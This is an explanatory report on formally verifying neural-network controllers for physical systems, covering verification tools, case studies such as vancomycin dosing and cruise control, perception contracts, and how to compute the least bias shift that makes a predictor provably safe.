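# Safety margins for learned controllers certified by formal verification

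## What is a learned controller, and what does it mean to verify one?

A controller is a device or program that steers a physical system, called the plant, by repeatedly measuring its state and choosing an action. The plant might be a car, an aircraft or a patient on an insulin pump. In a learned controller, at least part of the calculation comes from a function fitted to data, usually a neural network, instead of from equations written by an engineer. Such functions are useful for plants that are hard to model by hand, but they make errors, and nobody can tell how large the errors get or where they occur by inspecting thousands of fitted weights.

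Formal verification tries to prove that, for every input or starting state in a stated range, the system cannot do a specified harmful thing. This report calls a controller with such a proof "certified", even if no regulator has approved it. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the plant. When the proof fails, an engineer can sometimes make it succeed by adding a safety margin, which is a deliberate gap between a prediction or limit and the value that safety strictly requires.

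### The closed loop

Take a car that has to keep its distance from the car ahead. Radar measures the gap and the speeds. A learned predictor turns those readings into a stopping distance, and a control rule brakes if the gap is too short for it. The car slows, the gap changes, and a tenth of a second later the radar measures again. Plant and controller together form a closed loop, because each action alters the state on which the next action depends. If x is the present state, π the controller and f the plant's equation of motion, the next state is

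x′ = f(x, π(x)).

In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial for control engineers, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write the right-hand side as a single function g(x), the closed-loop map, so a closed-loop proof is a proof about g.

A learned function can play any of three roles in a control loop. It can estimate the current state, such as an aircraft's distance from the taxiway centre line, computed from a camera image. It can predict a quantity that the control rule uses, such as a stopping distance, the effect of a drug dose, or a value (one number that rates how safely the system will behave from a given state). Or it can choose the action itself, with no separate control rule. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) cites working examples of learned state estimators, plant models and control policies.

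Three notions recur in any proof about such a loop.

A *safety property* states that the closed loop never enters a given set of unsafe states. One example comes from ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for closed-loop verification tools, whose latest results appear in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). In this example, a lead car suddenly brakes, and for the next five seconds the gap behind it must be at least 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, or 52 metres at 30 metres per second.

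The *reachable set* contains all the states the closed loop can get to from the allowed starting states. For example, suppose a controller moves a cart on a rail halfway back to the zero mark at every step. If the cart starts within 1 metre of the mark, it will be within 0.5 metres after one step and within 0.25 metres after two. The loop is safe exactly when the reachable set and the unsafe set share no states.

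An *invariant* is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves after entering. The stretch of rail within 1 metre of the mark is one, since half of any distance below 1 metre is also below 1 metre. An invariant that contains every starting state and no unsafe state proves safety for all time, whereas a reachable-set computation usually stops at some horizon, like the five seconds above. It also removes the need to follow whole trajectories. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which uses a function h that is zero or positive on the candidate set and negative outside it. If h is smooth, its slope does not vanish on the boundary, and the plant moves in continuous time, it is enough to check at each boundary point that h is not decreasing along the plant's motion. The motion then never points out of the set,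 so no trajectory can leave it.

### Why checking the network alone is not enough

Many verification tools consider a network in isolation and check whether every input in a given range produces an output in a specified range. This is called open-loop verification. It covers a single use of the network, but not the plant's next state or the input the network will then receive.

Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, a paper on the verification tool of that name, trained a cruise-control network of five layers with 20 neurons each and tested it in a scenario where the lead car brakes hard. With a linear, discrete-time model of the cars, NNV proved the system safe when the lead car started at 29 to 30 metres per second, and found it unsafe when the lead car started below 27. With a continuous-time model that included a small friction term, every case they tested was unsafe. The network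 had not changed, so any input-output property it had under the first model still held under the second.

Timing can have the same effect. One ARCH-COMP26 benchmark requires a network to bring a pendulum's angle into a fixed range within half a second and keep it there until one second has passed. Three tools proved this for a controller that updates its torque every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. A fourth tool, immrax, can only model the network as responding continuously, and it found a starting state from which the pendulum under continuous control misses the range. Sasaki and colleagues report on another benchmark, in which networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. From an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, the aircraft stay clear of each other if the pilot always picks the middle permitted acceleration, but come too close if the pilot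 always picks the worst one.

An open-loop check can support a closed-loop proof only if someone has first used the plant's equations to derive the conditions the network must meet for the whole system to be safe.

### How a verifier works

Most of these networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If we fix which case applies at every unit, the whole network becomes a linear function, and linear inequalities are easy to solve.

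*Constraint solving* uses this directly. Marabou, a widely used constraint solver, takes the network's equations, the permitted input range and the negation of the property, and searches for values that satisfy them all. Any solution is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. The search is difficult because a network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2^300 combinations of cases, though a good solver rules out most of them without checking each one. Everett notes that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

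*Bound propagation with branch-and-bound* starts with approximate bounds and tightens them where needed. The verifier α,β-CROWN replaces each ReLU unit with two straight lines, one below its output and one above, and combines the lines backwards through the network to get a linear lower bound on the quantity of interest. If that bound is positive over the whole input range, the proof is complete. If not, the verifier splits the range into pieces and repeats the calculation on each, where the lines fit more closely.

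A small example shows why cutting helps. Let F(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.1, and suppose the property is that F stays above zero for x between −1 and 1. This is true, since the minimum is 0.1. Replace ReLU(x) by the valid lower bound 0, however, and what remains is −0.5x + 0.1, which falls to −0.4 at x = 1. Now cut the range at zero. On the left, ReLU(x) is exactly 0; on the right, it is exactly x; on both sides F is at least 0.1, and the proof goes through. (The lower line 0.5x would have worked without any cut. The α in the tool's name refers to optimising such slopes.)

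According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN first searches quickly for a counterexample, then makes one pass of bound propagation. After that, it splits the problem into pieces and processes tens of thousands of them in parallel on a graphics processor.

*Set propagation* follows the loop of network and plant step by step. The tool starts from the set of allowed starting states and computes a set that contains every action the network could output there. It then puts these states and actions through the plant's equations to get a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the process from that set. CORA, a tool from Munich, does this with sets called polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models (polynomials with an error term) of the plant.

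Overestimates compound because each step's overestimate is the next step's input. In the cart example, the controller outputs the correction u = −0.5x, so x′ = x + u. For x between −1 and 1, u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that tracks these intervals separately, without the dependence of u on x, computes that x′ lies between −1.5 and 1.5, but the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. After ten steps, the tool's interval extends about 58 metres either side of the mark, while the real cart is within a millimetre of it. Good set representations therefore preserve the dependence. According to Tran and colleagues, the "star sets" in NNV do this by writing state and action in terms of the same variables.

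### Proved, counterexample, unknown

A verifier returns one of three answers. "Proved" means the property holds for every input or starting state in the range. "Counterexample" means the verifier found an input or starting state for which the property fails, which anyone can confirm by running the network or simulating the loop. "Unknown" means the verifier ran out of time or its bounds were too loose to decide.

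A verifier is *sound* if it never returns "proved" when the property is false. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Overestimating the reachable set preserves soundness but loses completeness. If the enlarged set avoids the unsafe states, the true set does too, but if the enlarged set touches them, the true set may or may not. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) note in *Closing the Loop* that an inconclusive result from their own tool does not imply that the system is unsafe.

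Tran and colleagues ran several methods on one property of 45 networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The exact methods all found that 42 networks satisfy the property and 3 violate it. Marabou took 19,466 seconds in total, and NNV's exact star sets took 1,371. NNV's approximate star sets took only 52 seconds, but they proved the property for 29 networks and returned "unknown" for the other 16, 13 of which satisfy it. Exact analysis is often unavailable for closed loops, and NNV offers it only for linear plants.

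A program can give wrong answers even when the algorithm it implements is sound. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on a 2025 contest for open-loop tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Under the strict scoring, they counted wrong or unsupported answers from three of the seven ranked tools. Most came from a tool that relies on sampling and does not claim to be sound, but the other two gave seven between them. They also found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but, because of rounding, not on another.

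### What the tools can handle now

Current tools can verify quite large networks on their own. The 2025 contest, which α,β-CROWN won, included problems on networks of up to 138 million parameters, although not every tool attempted the largest. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on bound propagation with branch-and-bound, run on graphics processors.

Closed-loop verification lags well behind. No network in the 2026 ARCH-COMP benchmarks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and some of these small problems are still hard. Verifying a quadrotor with twelve state variables took CORA 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach nearly an hour. A third tool, JuliaReach, could verify it only after the starting set was shrunk a hundredfold in each direction that varied. No tool solved a spacecraft-docking problem with a simple plant but a nonlinear speed limit. CORA's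 simulations of it looked stable, but its computed reachable set diverged.

CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, tries to apply open-loop verification methods to the closed loop. It unrolls all the time steps into one large graph in which the plant's equations, like the neurons, appear as nodes with linear bounds. It can then split the problem at a neuron or at the plant's state at any step, not only at the start. On twelve ARCH-COMP instances, it proved six of the eight properties that hold and computed reachable sets for the four that do not. It failed on the quadrotor and docking problems. CORA, the best of the older tools compared, handled eight of the twelve instances. On a steering problem, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, compared with 3,941 for an earlier constraint-based tool and 13 for CORA. The instances were converted to discrete time, so these figures are not directly comparable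 with the competition's own.

The difficulty of verification depends partly on the controller, not just on the tool. ARCH-COMP26 includes a navigation task with two networks of the same size, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained on whole sets of states to tolerate uncertainty. CORA proved both safe, taking 412 seconds for the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds for the other. One way to get a proof is therefore to change the controller, usually by retraining it. Li and colleagues describe adding counterexamples to the training data and training directly on the verifier's bounds. In one quadrotor example, training on the bounds produced a model that was five times faster to verify than the one trained on counterexamples.

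However, retraining can change every weight, including those behind predictions that were already good, and the new network must be verified from scratch. Often the engineer has a predictor that works well nearly everywhere but errs slightly on the unsafe side in some places. If such a predictor fails verification, what is the smallest change that would make the proof succeed?

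## What must a predictor satisfy for the whole system to be safe?

Induction can reduce a claim about every future step to an open-loop check. Suppose an engineer finds a set of safe states and a condition ψ on the controller's output such that the next state is in the set whenever the current state is in the set and the output meets ψ. The open-loop check is then whether the network meets ψ on every input it can receive in those states. If it does, the set is an invariant, so a system that starts in the set stays in it.

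Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the pattern as two claims:

ψ(N), and for every function f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

Here N is the network, S the ordinary software around it, W the model of the plant and Φ the safety property. The second claim does not involve N, so a person can prove it once, with whatever mathematics the plant needs, and retraining the network does not invalidate the proof. The first claim involves neither the plant nor time.

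### A car in a cross-wind

Their smallest example shows how much a single inequality can carry. A car drives along a straight road in a cross-wind. At each step the wind speed changes by at most 1, the car moves sideways by its own sideways velocity plus the wind speed, and a sensor reports the new position with an error of at most 0.25. The network receives the latest reading s′ and the one before it, s, and outputs a change in velocity u. The condition ψ is

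|u + 2s′ − s| < 1.25 whenever both readings lie within 3.25 of the centre line.

So the ideal output is s − 2s′, and the network may miss it by up to 1.25.

To see why this is enough, let p and p′ be the last two true positions, e and e′ the two sensor errors, and δ the network's miss. Velocity and wind together have just carried the car from p to p′, so their sum is p′ − p. Adding the network's output changes that sum to −p′ + e − 2e′ + δ. The next step adds it, plus the next change in the wind, g, to p′, and the old position cancels:

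p″ = e − 2e′ + δ + g.

The absolute value of the right-hand side is less than 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.25 + 1 = 3. If the last two positions were within 3 of the centre line, the readings were within 3.25, so ψ applied and the next position is also within 3.

The sum works as an error budget. Of the 3 units, wind accounts for 1 and the sensor for 0.75, which leaves 1.25 for the network's error. With a perfect sensor, the network's error could be almost 2. Daggitt and colleagues carried out the infinite-time proof in four proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical argument.

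### Vancomycert: a ceiling on every dose

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) applies the pattern to vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fails to treat the infection at low ones. Every 12 hours, a network takes the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and outputs a dose. The safety property is that the concentration never exceeds a limit, C_safe.

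The plant is a one-compartment model, which treats the body as one well-mixed volume V. The drug enters the blood at a rate set by an absorption constant ka and leaves it at a rate set by an elimination constant ke. A dose D given at time zero produces the concentration

C(D, t) = D · ka / (V(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t)).

This curve rises, peaks at t* = ln(ka/ke) / (ka − ke) and then decays. Doubling the dose doubles the whole curve, so the peak is κD, where κ is the peak concentration per unit dose:

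κ = ka / (V(ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t*) − e^(−ka·t*)).

After several doses, the total concentration is the sum of their curves. (Sirman and colleagues call this sum an overestimate. In this model it is exact, because the equations are linear.)

Now take the moment at which the network chooses a dose f(c) for a patient whose current concentration is c. The condition ψ is that c plus the peak of the new dose stays within the limit:

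c + κ·f(c) ≤ C_safe, or equivalently f(c) ≤ (C_safe − c) / κ.

The proof is by induction over doses and assumes that the concentration has stayed within the limit so far. The theorem requires the dosing interval to be at least t*, so all earlier doses are past their peaks and their combined contribution can only fall from c. The new dose adds at most κ·f(c). The total therefore stays within C_safe until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

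To illustrate the size of the ceiling, suppose ka = 1 per hour, ke = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres (these are not clinical values from the paper). The peak comes after about 2.6 hours, and κ is about 0.0155 per litre, so a 1,000 mg dose alone would produce a peak of 15.5 mg/L. If the limit is 20 mg/L and the current level is 12 mg/L, the largest permitted dose is (20 − 12)/κ, or about 517 mg.

That ceiling is lower than safety requires. The old 12 mg/L is already falling while the new dose is being absorbed, so in this example the true peak after 517 mg is only about 17.7 mg/L. ψ is therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary, and a network that violates it slightly may never cause an overdose. The engineer gives up the remaining 2.3 mg/L to get a condition that is linear in the dose, because Marabou can only handle linear conditions.

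#### Who proves what

Sirman and colleagues write the specification once, in a language called Vehicle, which translates it into queries for Marabou and definitions for the proof assistant Rocq. The Rocq proof covers the exponentials, the location of the peak and the induction, and it holds for any positive ka, ke and V with ka ≠ ke. Daggitt and colleagues, in a longer account of the same case study, put its length at about 1,200 lines. Marabou checks ψ on the network, which has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, for every concentration from 0 to C_safe and for every patient aged 18 to 89, weighing 50 to 100 kg, with a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C and a white cell count of 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre. Each Marabou run uses one setting of ka, ke and V, so a patient with different constants needs a new run but no new Rocq proof.

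The exponentials in κ are generally irrational, and Vehicle cannot express them. The engineer supplies an upper and a lower bound for each, Rocq checks the bounds, and the specification combines them so that it never underestimates κ. The right combination depends on the signs of ka − ke and the difference of exponentials. If ka > ke, both are positive, and a safe estimate needs the upper bound for e^(−ke·t*) and the lower bound for e^(−ka·t*). If ka < ke, both are negative and the bounds swap. The main text of *Vancomycert* prints the two cases the wrong way round, and following it would underestimate κ and permit doses that are slightly too large. The code in its appendix and the listing in Daggitt and colleagues have the cases the right way round, so the error does not affect the verified result.

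#### An offset, and a split near the limit

Marabou works on the negation of each property and does not support strict inequalities, so it cannot handle an "at most" property, whose negation is "strictly more than". Sirman and colleagues therefore state the properties with strict inequalities. The Rocq proof needs doses that are never negative, which they restate as "every dose is above zero". But the network's last unit is a ReLU, which can output exactly zero, so they add a small positive offset when they export the network.

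The strict version of ψ then fails at the limit, since a patient at exactly C_safe would need a negative dose. They therefore split the property in two. Up to 99% of the limit, the network must satisfy the strict ψ. From 99% to 100%, it must output less than a tiny ε, and they treat any dose below ε as zero. They prove in Rocq that the two parts together imply the original condition. In the example above, the split falls at 19.8 mg/L, where ψ would still allow about 13 mg.

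The offset serves only to satisfy the positivity condition. It raises every dose, which works against preventing an overdose, whereas an engineer who wanted ψ itself to hold would add a constant on the safe side.

#### Gaps in the argument

Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom. Vehicle does not pass Rocq a certificate that it could recheck, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the theorem.

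The theorem also covers slightly less than its wording suggests, because its total includes only the doses that the controller gave. Drug already in the blood at the start affects the choice of the first dose but is not counted in the total. The induction would still work with an extra term for that drug, provided its level was already falling.

Finally, the proof covers only overdose, so a network that gave every patient almost nothing would pass. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on simulated patients and did not evaluate how well it treats them.

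### VerSAILLE: conditions from existing safety proofs

Sirman and colleagues worked out ψ by hand from the drug equations. For many vehicles and aircraft, control engineers have already proved which actions are safe. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a method called VerSAILLE that obtains ψ from those proofs.

Differential dynamic logic is a logic for programs that mix ordinary instructions with differential equations. A single formula can express that the cars never collide, however many times the controller and plant take turns. A *control envelope* is a controller in this logic that permits a range of actions in each state instead of picking one. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) starts with a very simple envelope before moving on to a highway-driving proof. A car at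 position p must keep p above zero, and its controller sets a velocity v at least every T seconds. The envelope therefore permits only velocities for which p + vT > 0. A proof that the envelope is safe covers all of the infinitely many controllers that never leave it.

In VerSAILLE, an engineer first proves the envelope safe in KeYmaera X, the proof assistant for this logic, and records the invariant used. A tool called ModelPlex then turns the envelope into a formula that specifies which outputs are permitted for each input. Finally, a network verifier searches for an input inside the invariant at which the network's output violates the formula. If a sound verifier proves that none exists, a theorem in the paper guarantees that the loop containing the network is safe for unlimited time.

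#### Cruise control

In their cruise-control example, the car ahead drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap, s the closing speed and B the strongest braking. The invariant is that p is positive and at least s²/(2B), the emergency braking distance. Full braking is always permitted. Any other acceleration a, held for the T seconds until the next decision, is permitted if the remaining gap still exceeds the braking distance:

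p − sT − aT²/2 > (s + aT)² / (2B),

with a further condition for cases where the cars stop closing partway through the interval. (Closing speed is positive here. The paper's own sign for acceleration differs between its main text and its appendix.)

Teuber and colleagues set the control interval T to 0.1 and the maximum braking B to 100. That braking would be about ten times gravity if the units are metres and seconds, so this is a benchmark and not a model of a real car. At a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, the braking distance is 3.125, so the state is inside the invariant. Coasting for one interval would shrink the gap to 2.5, which is less than the braking distance, so the car has to brake at about 22 or harder. Near this state, the larger of their two trained networks chose the wrong action, and a simulated run ended in a crash.

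Because the condition contains squared speeds, verifiers limited to linear conditions cannot check it directly. The tool N³V cuts the input space into pieces, encloses the curved constraints between straight lines and passes each piece to a linear verifier. It then rechecks each apparent counterexample against the exact formula. This recheck takes little computation because a ReLU network is a linear function around any given counterexample.

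N³V found that the larger network, with four layers of 64 units, chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and it mapped all of them. After two rounds of retraining, with about 13% of training runs starting in the mapped regions, N³V proved the network safe everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with low relative speeds, where an emergency-braking backup can take over. The proof took about two minutes to compute and holds for unlimited time. Of four reachable-set tools run on 0.009% of the same states, only NNV proved any safety, and only for 0.1 seconds, after 711 seconds of computing.

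#### Aircraft collision avoidance

The second case study uses neural networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend, and an envelope that other researchers had already proved safe. There is one network for each of eight possible previous advisories, and each has six hidden layers of 45 units. Teuber and colleagues examined encounters with an aircraft in level flight. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed. For each of the other six, N³V listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network has told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then tells the pilot to descend. Six seconds later, the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

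The two positive results are narrow. When the other aircraft was not in level flight, a partial search found counterexamples for those networks too. The analysis also leaves out the output "clear of conflict", so it covers the advice the networks give when they raise an alert but not whether they raise it in time.

In both case studies, a theorem proves that the envelope is safe for the plant model, and the check on the network covers every input in the stated range. A written mathematical proof combines these results, but no proof assistant has checked the combined result. Daggitt and colleagues built their Vehicle pipeline partly to make such a check possible.

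### Perception contracts: when nobody can describe the inputs

So far, the permitted inputs have been a few numbers in known ranges. If the predictor reads camera images, its permitted inputs are all the pictures the camera could take from a given position in any light or weather. No formula describes that set, so no verifier can check ψ over it.

A *perception contract* moves the condition from the image to the estimate. It assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates, and has to meet two requirements. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define them roughly as follows:

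- *Conformance*: for every state x and every environmental condition in a stated range, the estimate that the perception system outputs lies in M(x).
- *Correctness*: the closed loop stays safe if the controller receives any estimate from M(x), however unfavourable.

If both hold in every state the loop can reach, the real loop is safe. The one-step form of correctness in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) requires that, from any state x in the safe set, acting on any estimate in M(x) leads back into the safe set.

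The earlier cart, which moves halfway back to the zero mark at each step, now has to stay within 1 metre of the mark. If its controller uses a camera estimate of the position x with error e, the next position is 0.5x − 0.5e. The cart stays in range as long as the error is no larger than 2 − |x|. The camera may therefore be wrong by 2 metres at the mark, but by only 1 metre at the edge of the range. A contract can allow these larger errors near the mark, whereas a single error limit for all positions would have to be 1 metre.

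Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, make the same observation about lane keeping, where a car in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead tolerates more error than one near the edge. They construct contracts automatically. A decision-tree learner proposes a contract that covers the errors seen on a set of images, and a verification engine either proves that the contract preserves the invariant or returns a counterexample for the next attempt. They applied the method to a lane-tracking vehicle and a farm robot that follows crop rows. An earlier paper, *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), studied vision-based lane keeping with LaneNet, a network that detects lane markings.

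Astorga and colleagues state that correctness can be proved formally, but conformance can only be tested, because there is no formal account of which images belong to which true state. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) accordingly describes perception contracts as assuming an accuracy bound sufficient for the closed-loop proof.

### Refining a contract when the proof fails

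A contract wide enough to include every error may be too wide for the correctness proof. DaRePC, an algorithm by Li, Yang and colleagues, resolves this conflict by requiring the system to work under fewer conditions.

The algorithm first samples states and lighting conditions and records the perception system's estimates. One regression fits the centre of M(x), and a second fits a radius large enough to contain a chosen share of the samples. The algorithm then computes the reachable set under the contract. If this set stays inside the required region, the algorithm stops. If the set lies wholly outside the region at some moment, the algorithm reports a counterexample. If the set is partly outside, the algorithm splits the starting states, discards lighting conditions in which the estimates are poor, fits a new contract and tries again.

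The main test simulated an aircraft landing by camera, starting 2.3 km from touchdown and 120 metres up. It ran real perception code on simulated images, with varying scene brightness and sun angle. The study required 90% conformance to within 1 percentage point at 99.9% confidence. The standard formula, ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) with δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, gives about 34,500 samples, and the study used 40,000.

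For one set of starting positions, DaRePC succeeded after 12 rounds, with a contract that contained 92.4% of the samples. The lighting conditions it kept form an irregular region. The algorithm discarded some conditions with nearly normal brightness because glare from the sun hid the runway markings, but kept some dim ones in which the sun helped. All 30 random test flights under the kept conditions were safe. Of 10 flights under discarded conditions, 8 left the required region. For a second set of starting positions, the algorithm reported a counterexample, and all 30 test flights from there failed.

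These are good results, but they do not prove that the aircraft lands safely, because the theorem requires every estimate to lie in the contract. In the 30 safe flights, 98.6% did, which leaves about 14 estimates per flight outside it, and one flight left the computed reachable set. The theorem proves that the landing is safe if the estimates conform, while the evidence that these landings were safe comes from the simulations. The confidence figure is also somewhat optimistic, since the formula applies to a contract chosen before the data are drawn, but DaRePC fits the contract to the same samples.

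The conformance target may have to be lowered considerably. In a second case study, in which a drone flies through a series of gates, the perception was so sensitive that the target was only 70%. DaRePC reached 72.4% after 23 rounds. All 20 test flights under the remaining conditions were safe, while 19 of 20 under the discarded conditions were unsafe.

In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) return to the landing problem with a different correctness proof. They use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every motion of the system until the system reaches a target region, here a deviation of less than 3.6 metres from the planned approach. They divide the states into small cells and use CROWN, a bound-propagation tool, to show that the quantity falls in each cell for every estimate the contract allows. They used both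 simulated images and Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports with varying light and snow, and found workable conditions for both sets. As before, the evidence that the predictor meets the contract comes from samples.

A working controller receives an estimate of the state and must account for where the true state might be. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) train a network that takes an estimate and outputs an ellipsoid meant to contain the true value. The guarantee is statistical, and on test data the ellipsoid missed the true value less than 0.2% of the time. A real quadcopter that used these ellipsoids landed safely on a pad, while one that relied on the raw estimates did not.

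DaRePC leaves the perception network unchanged and narrows the claim about it until the proof succeeds. An engineer who cannot exclude bad light or low sun from the claim must instead shift the predictor's output far enough towards the safe side to meet ψ, either while the system runs or in advance.

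## How does shifting a prediction make a controller provably safe?

The condition ψ often limits the output in only one direction. For example, a stopping-distance predictor may overestimate but must never underestimate, and a dosing network must never exceed the dose ceiling. If a trained predictor violates such a condition by a bounded amount, adding one constant to its output removes every violation without changing the weights.

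Let x be the predictor's input, X the range of inputs that the proof has to cover, p(x) the prediction and r(x) the smallest value that safety allows at x. The engineer adds a constant b, the bias shift, and needs

p(x) + b ≥ r(x) for every x in X.

### The least sufficient shift

Rearranged, the requirement is b ≥ r(x) − p(x). The right-hand side is the shortfall at x, the amount by which the prediction falls on the unsafe side. It is negative wherever the predictor has room to spare. One constant has to cover the shortfall at every input, so the least sufficient shift is

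b* = sup (r(x) − p(x)), taken over all x in X.

"Sup" means the largest shortfall or, if there is no largest, the value the shortfalls approach from below. Any b ≥ b* meets the requirement, and any smaller b fails at some input. If b* is zero or negative, the predictor already meets the condition. If the shortfall has no upper limit on X, no constant b is enough.

For a ceiling, the signs reverse. In the vancomycin example, the engineer would subtract b from every dose, and b* would be the largest amount by which a dose exceeds (C_safe − c)/κ. The controller would also need to replace any negative result with zero, which stays within the ceiling because the ceiling is never negative.

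b* depends only on the worst input, so a predictor with a tiny average error can still need a large shift. *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow* (2022) poses the same kind of problem for networks used in place of an electricity grid's equations. It maximises the prediction minus the true value over all inputs for which the prediction is within limits, and calls the maximum a performance guarantee.

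### A worked example: when to brake

A car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, and full braking slows it by 6 m/s². It needs a distance of

r(v) = v²/(2 · 6) = v²/12

to stop. The same v²/(2B) term appears in the starting condition for highway driving in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, which also counts the stopping distance of the car ahead. Suppose that a learned predictor estimates the distance, for speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, as

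p(v) = v + 3·max(0, v − 15).

The car brakes fully, and holds the brake until it stops, once the gap d falls to p(v) + b.

This rule is safe if p(v) + b ≥ r(v) at every speed. Before the car brakes, d is greater than p(v) + b and therefore greater than r(v). Under full braking, d shrinks by v metres per second, and v²/12 shrinks at the same rate, (v/6) · 6 = v. The difference d − r(v) therefore stays constant, and it is still zero or positive when the car stops. The states with d ≥ r(v) thus form an invariant. The car must start in one of these states, and the controller must check the gap continuously. If it checked only every tenth of a second, a car at 30 m/s could travel another 3 metres before braking, and r(v) would have to include that distance.

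To find b*, take the two branches of the predictor separately. The shortfall is

- v²/12 − v = v(v − 12)/12 for speeds up to 15 m/s,
- v²/12 − 4v + 45 = (v − 18)(v − 30)/12 for speeds from 15 to 30 m/s.

It is positive only between 12 and 18 m/s. It rises up to 15 m/s and falls after that, so the peak is at 15 m/s, where the car needs 18.75 metres and the predictor gives 15. Hence b* = 3.75 metres. Without the shift, a car at 15 m/s would hit the obstacle at about 6.7 m/s. With it, the car stops just as the gap reaches zero. (An engineer who wants some gap left over has to add that too.)

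| Speed (m/s) | Distance needed (m) | Prediction (m) | After the shift (m) | Car brakes early by (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 9.75 | 6.75 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 15.75 | 3.75 |
| 15 | 18.75 | 15 | 18.75 | 0 |
| 18 | 27 | 27 | 30.75 | 3.75 |
| 24 | 48 | 51 | 54.75 | 6.75 |
| 30 | 75 | 75 | 78.75 | 3.75 |

The predictor underestimated the braking distance over only a fifth of the speed range, but the shift adds 3.75 metres to its prediction at every speed. The excess is largest at 6 and 24 m/s, where the predictor already overestimated the distance by 3 metres. At 6 m/s, the car now brakes at more than three times the distance it needs. Averaged over all speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, it brakes 5 metres early.

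### The price of a loose bound

Computing b* exactly is a global optimisation problem that a verifier may not finish solving, but an upper bound is enough. If a sound verifier proves that the shortfall is at most U everywhere in X, then U is at least b* and is therefore a valid shift. The proof doesn't need the excess U − b*, which makes the controller more conservative than necessary at every input.

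The braking example shows how large the excess can get. Both p and r increase with speed, so the shortfall between speeds v₁ and v₂ is at most r(v₂) − p(v₁). A crude verifier could divide the speed range into equal pieces, compute this bound on each piece and return the largest bound.

| Width of each piece (m/s) | Proved bound U (m) | Excess over b* (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (no cuts) | 75.00 | 71.25 |
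| 5 | 20.00 | 16.25 |
| 1 | 6.33 | 2.58 |
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 0.25 |

All four bounds are sound, but the first would make the controller useless because the car would brake about 75 metres too early at walking pace or slower.

Real verifiers lose accuracy for similar reasons. *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks* (2022) covers networks that work backwards from measurements to quantities such as position. Its method encloses curved functions such as x² between straight segments and computes the network's largest error under that enclosure. The result can be higher than the true maximum error but never lower. For x between 1 and 15, five segments below the curve and four above keep the enclosure of x² within 2% of the function's range, or about 4.5 on a range of 224.

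Sometimes a verifier can prove only a loose bound. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) studied a highway motion predictor that should never suggest a large leftward velocity when there is a vehicle on the left. For five networks, the verifier found the exact maximum leftward velocity in that situation, which ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 m/s. For the largest network, with four layers of 60 units, the verifier ran out of time before finding the maximum, but it proved in about three hours that the velocity never exceeds 3 m/s. Any margin based on that result has to assume 3 m/s, although the true maximum may be much lower.

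An engineer can also build the allowance for a loose verifier into training. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020) trained a steering controller together with a second network whose zero level marks the boundary of an invariant. At that boundary, the second network's value has to fall along the car's motion. Verification failed when they trained the value merely to fall, but succeeded when they trained it to fall at a rate of at least 0.01. The 0.01 made up for errors from the solver's interval arithmetic and its straight-line approximation of the activation function. They warn that a larger allowance does not always help. Where the car's state changes fast, the rate can be strongly negative even though the motion only just points inward, and a small error in the computed slope can then reverse the rate's sign.

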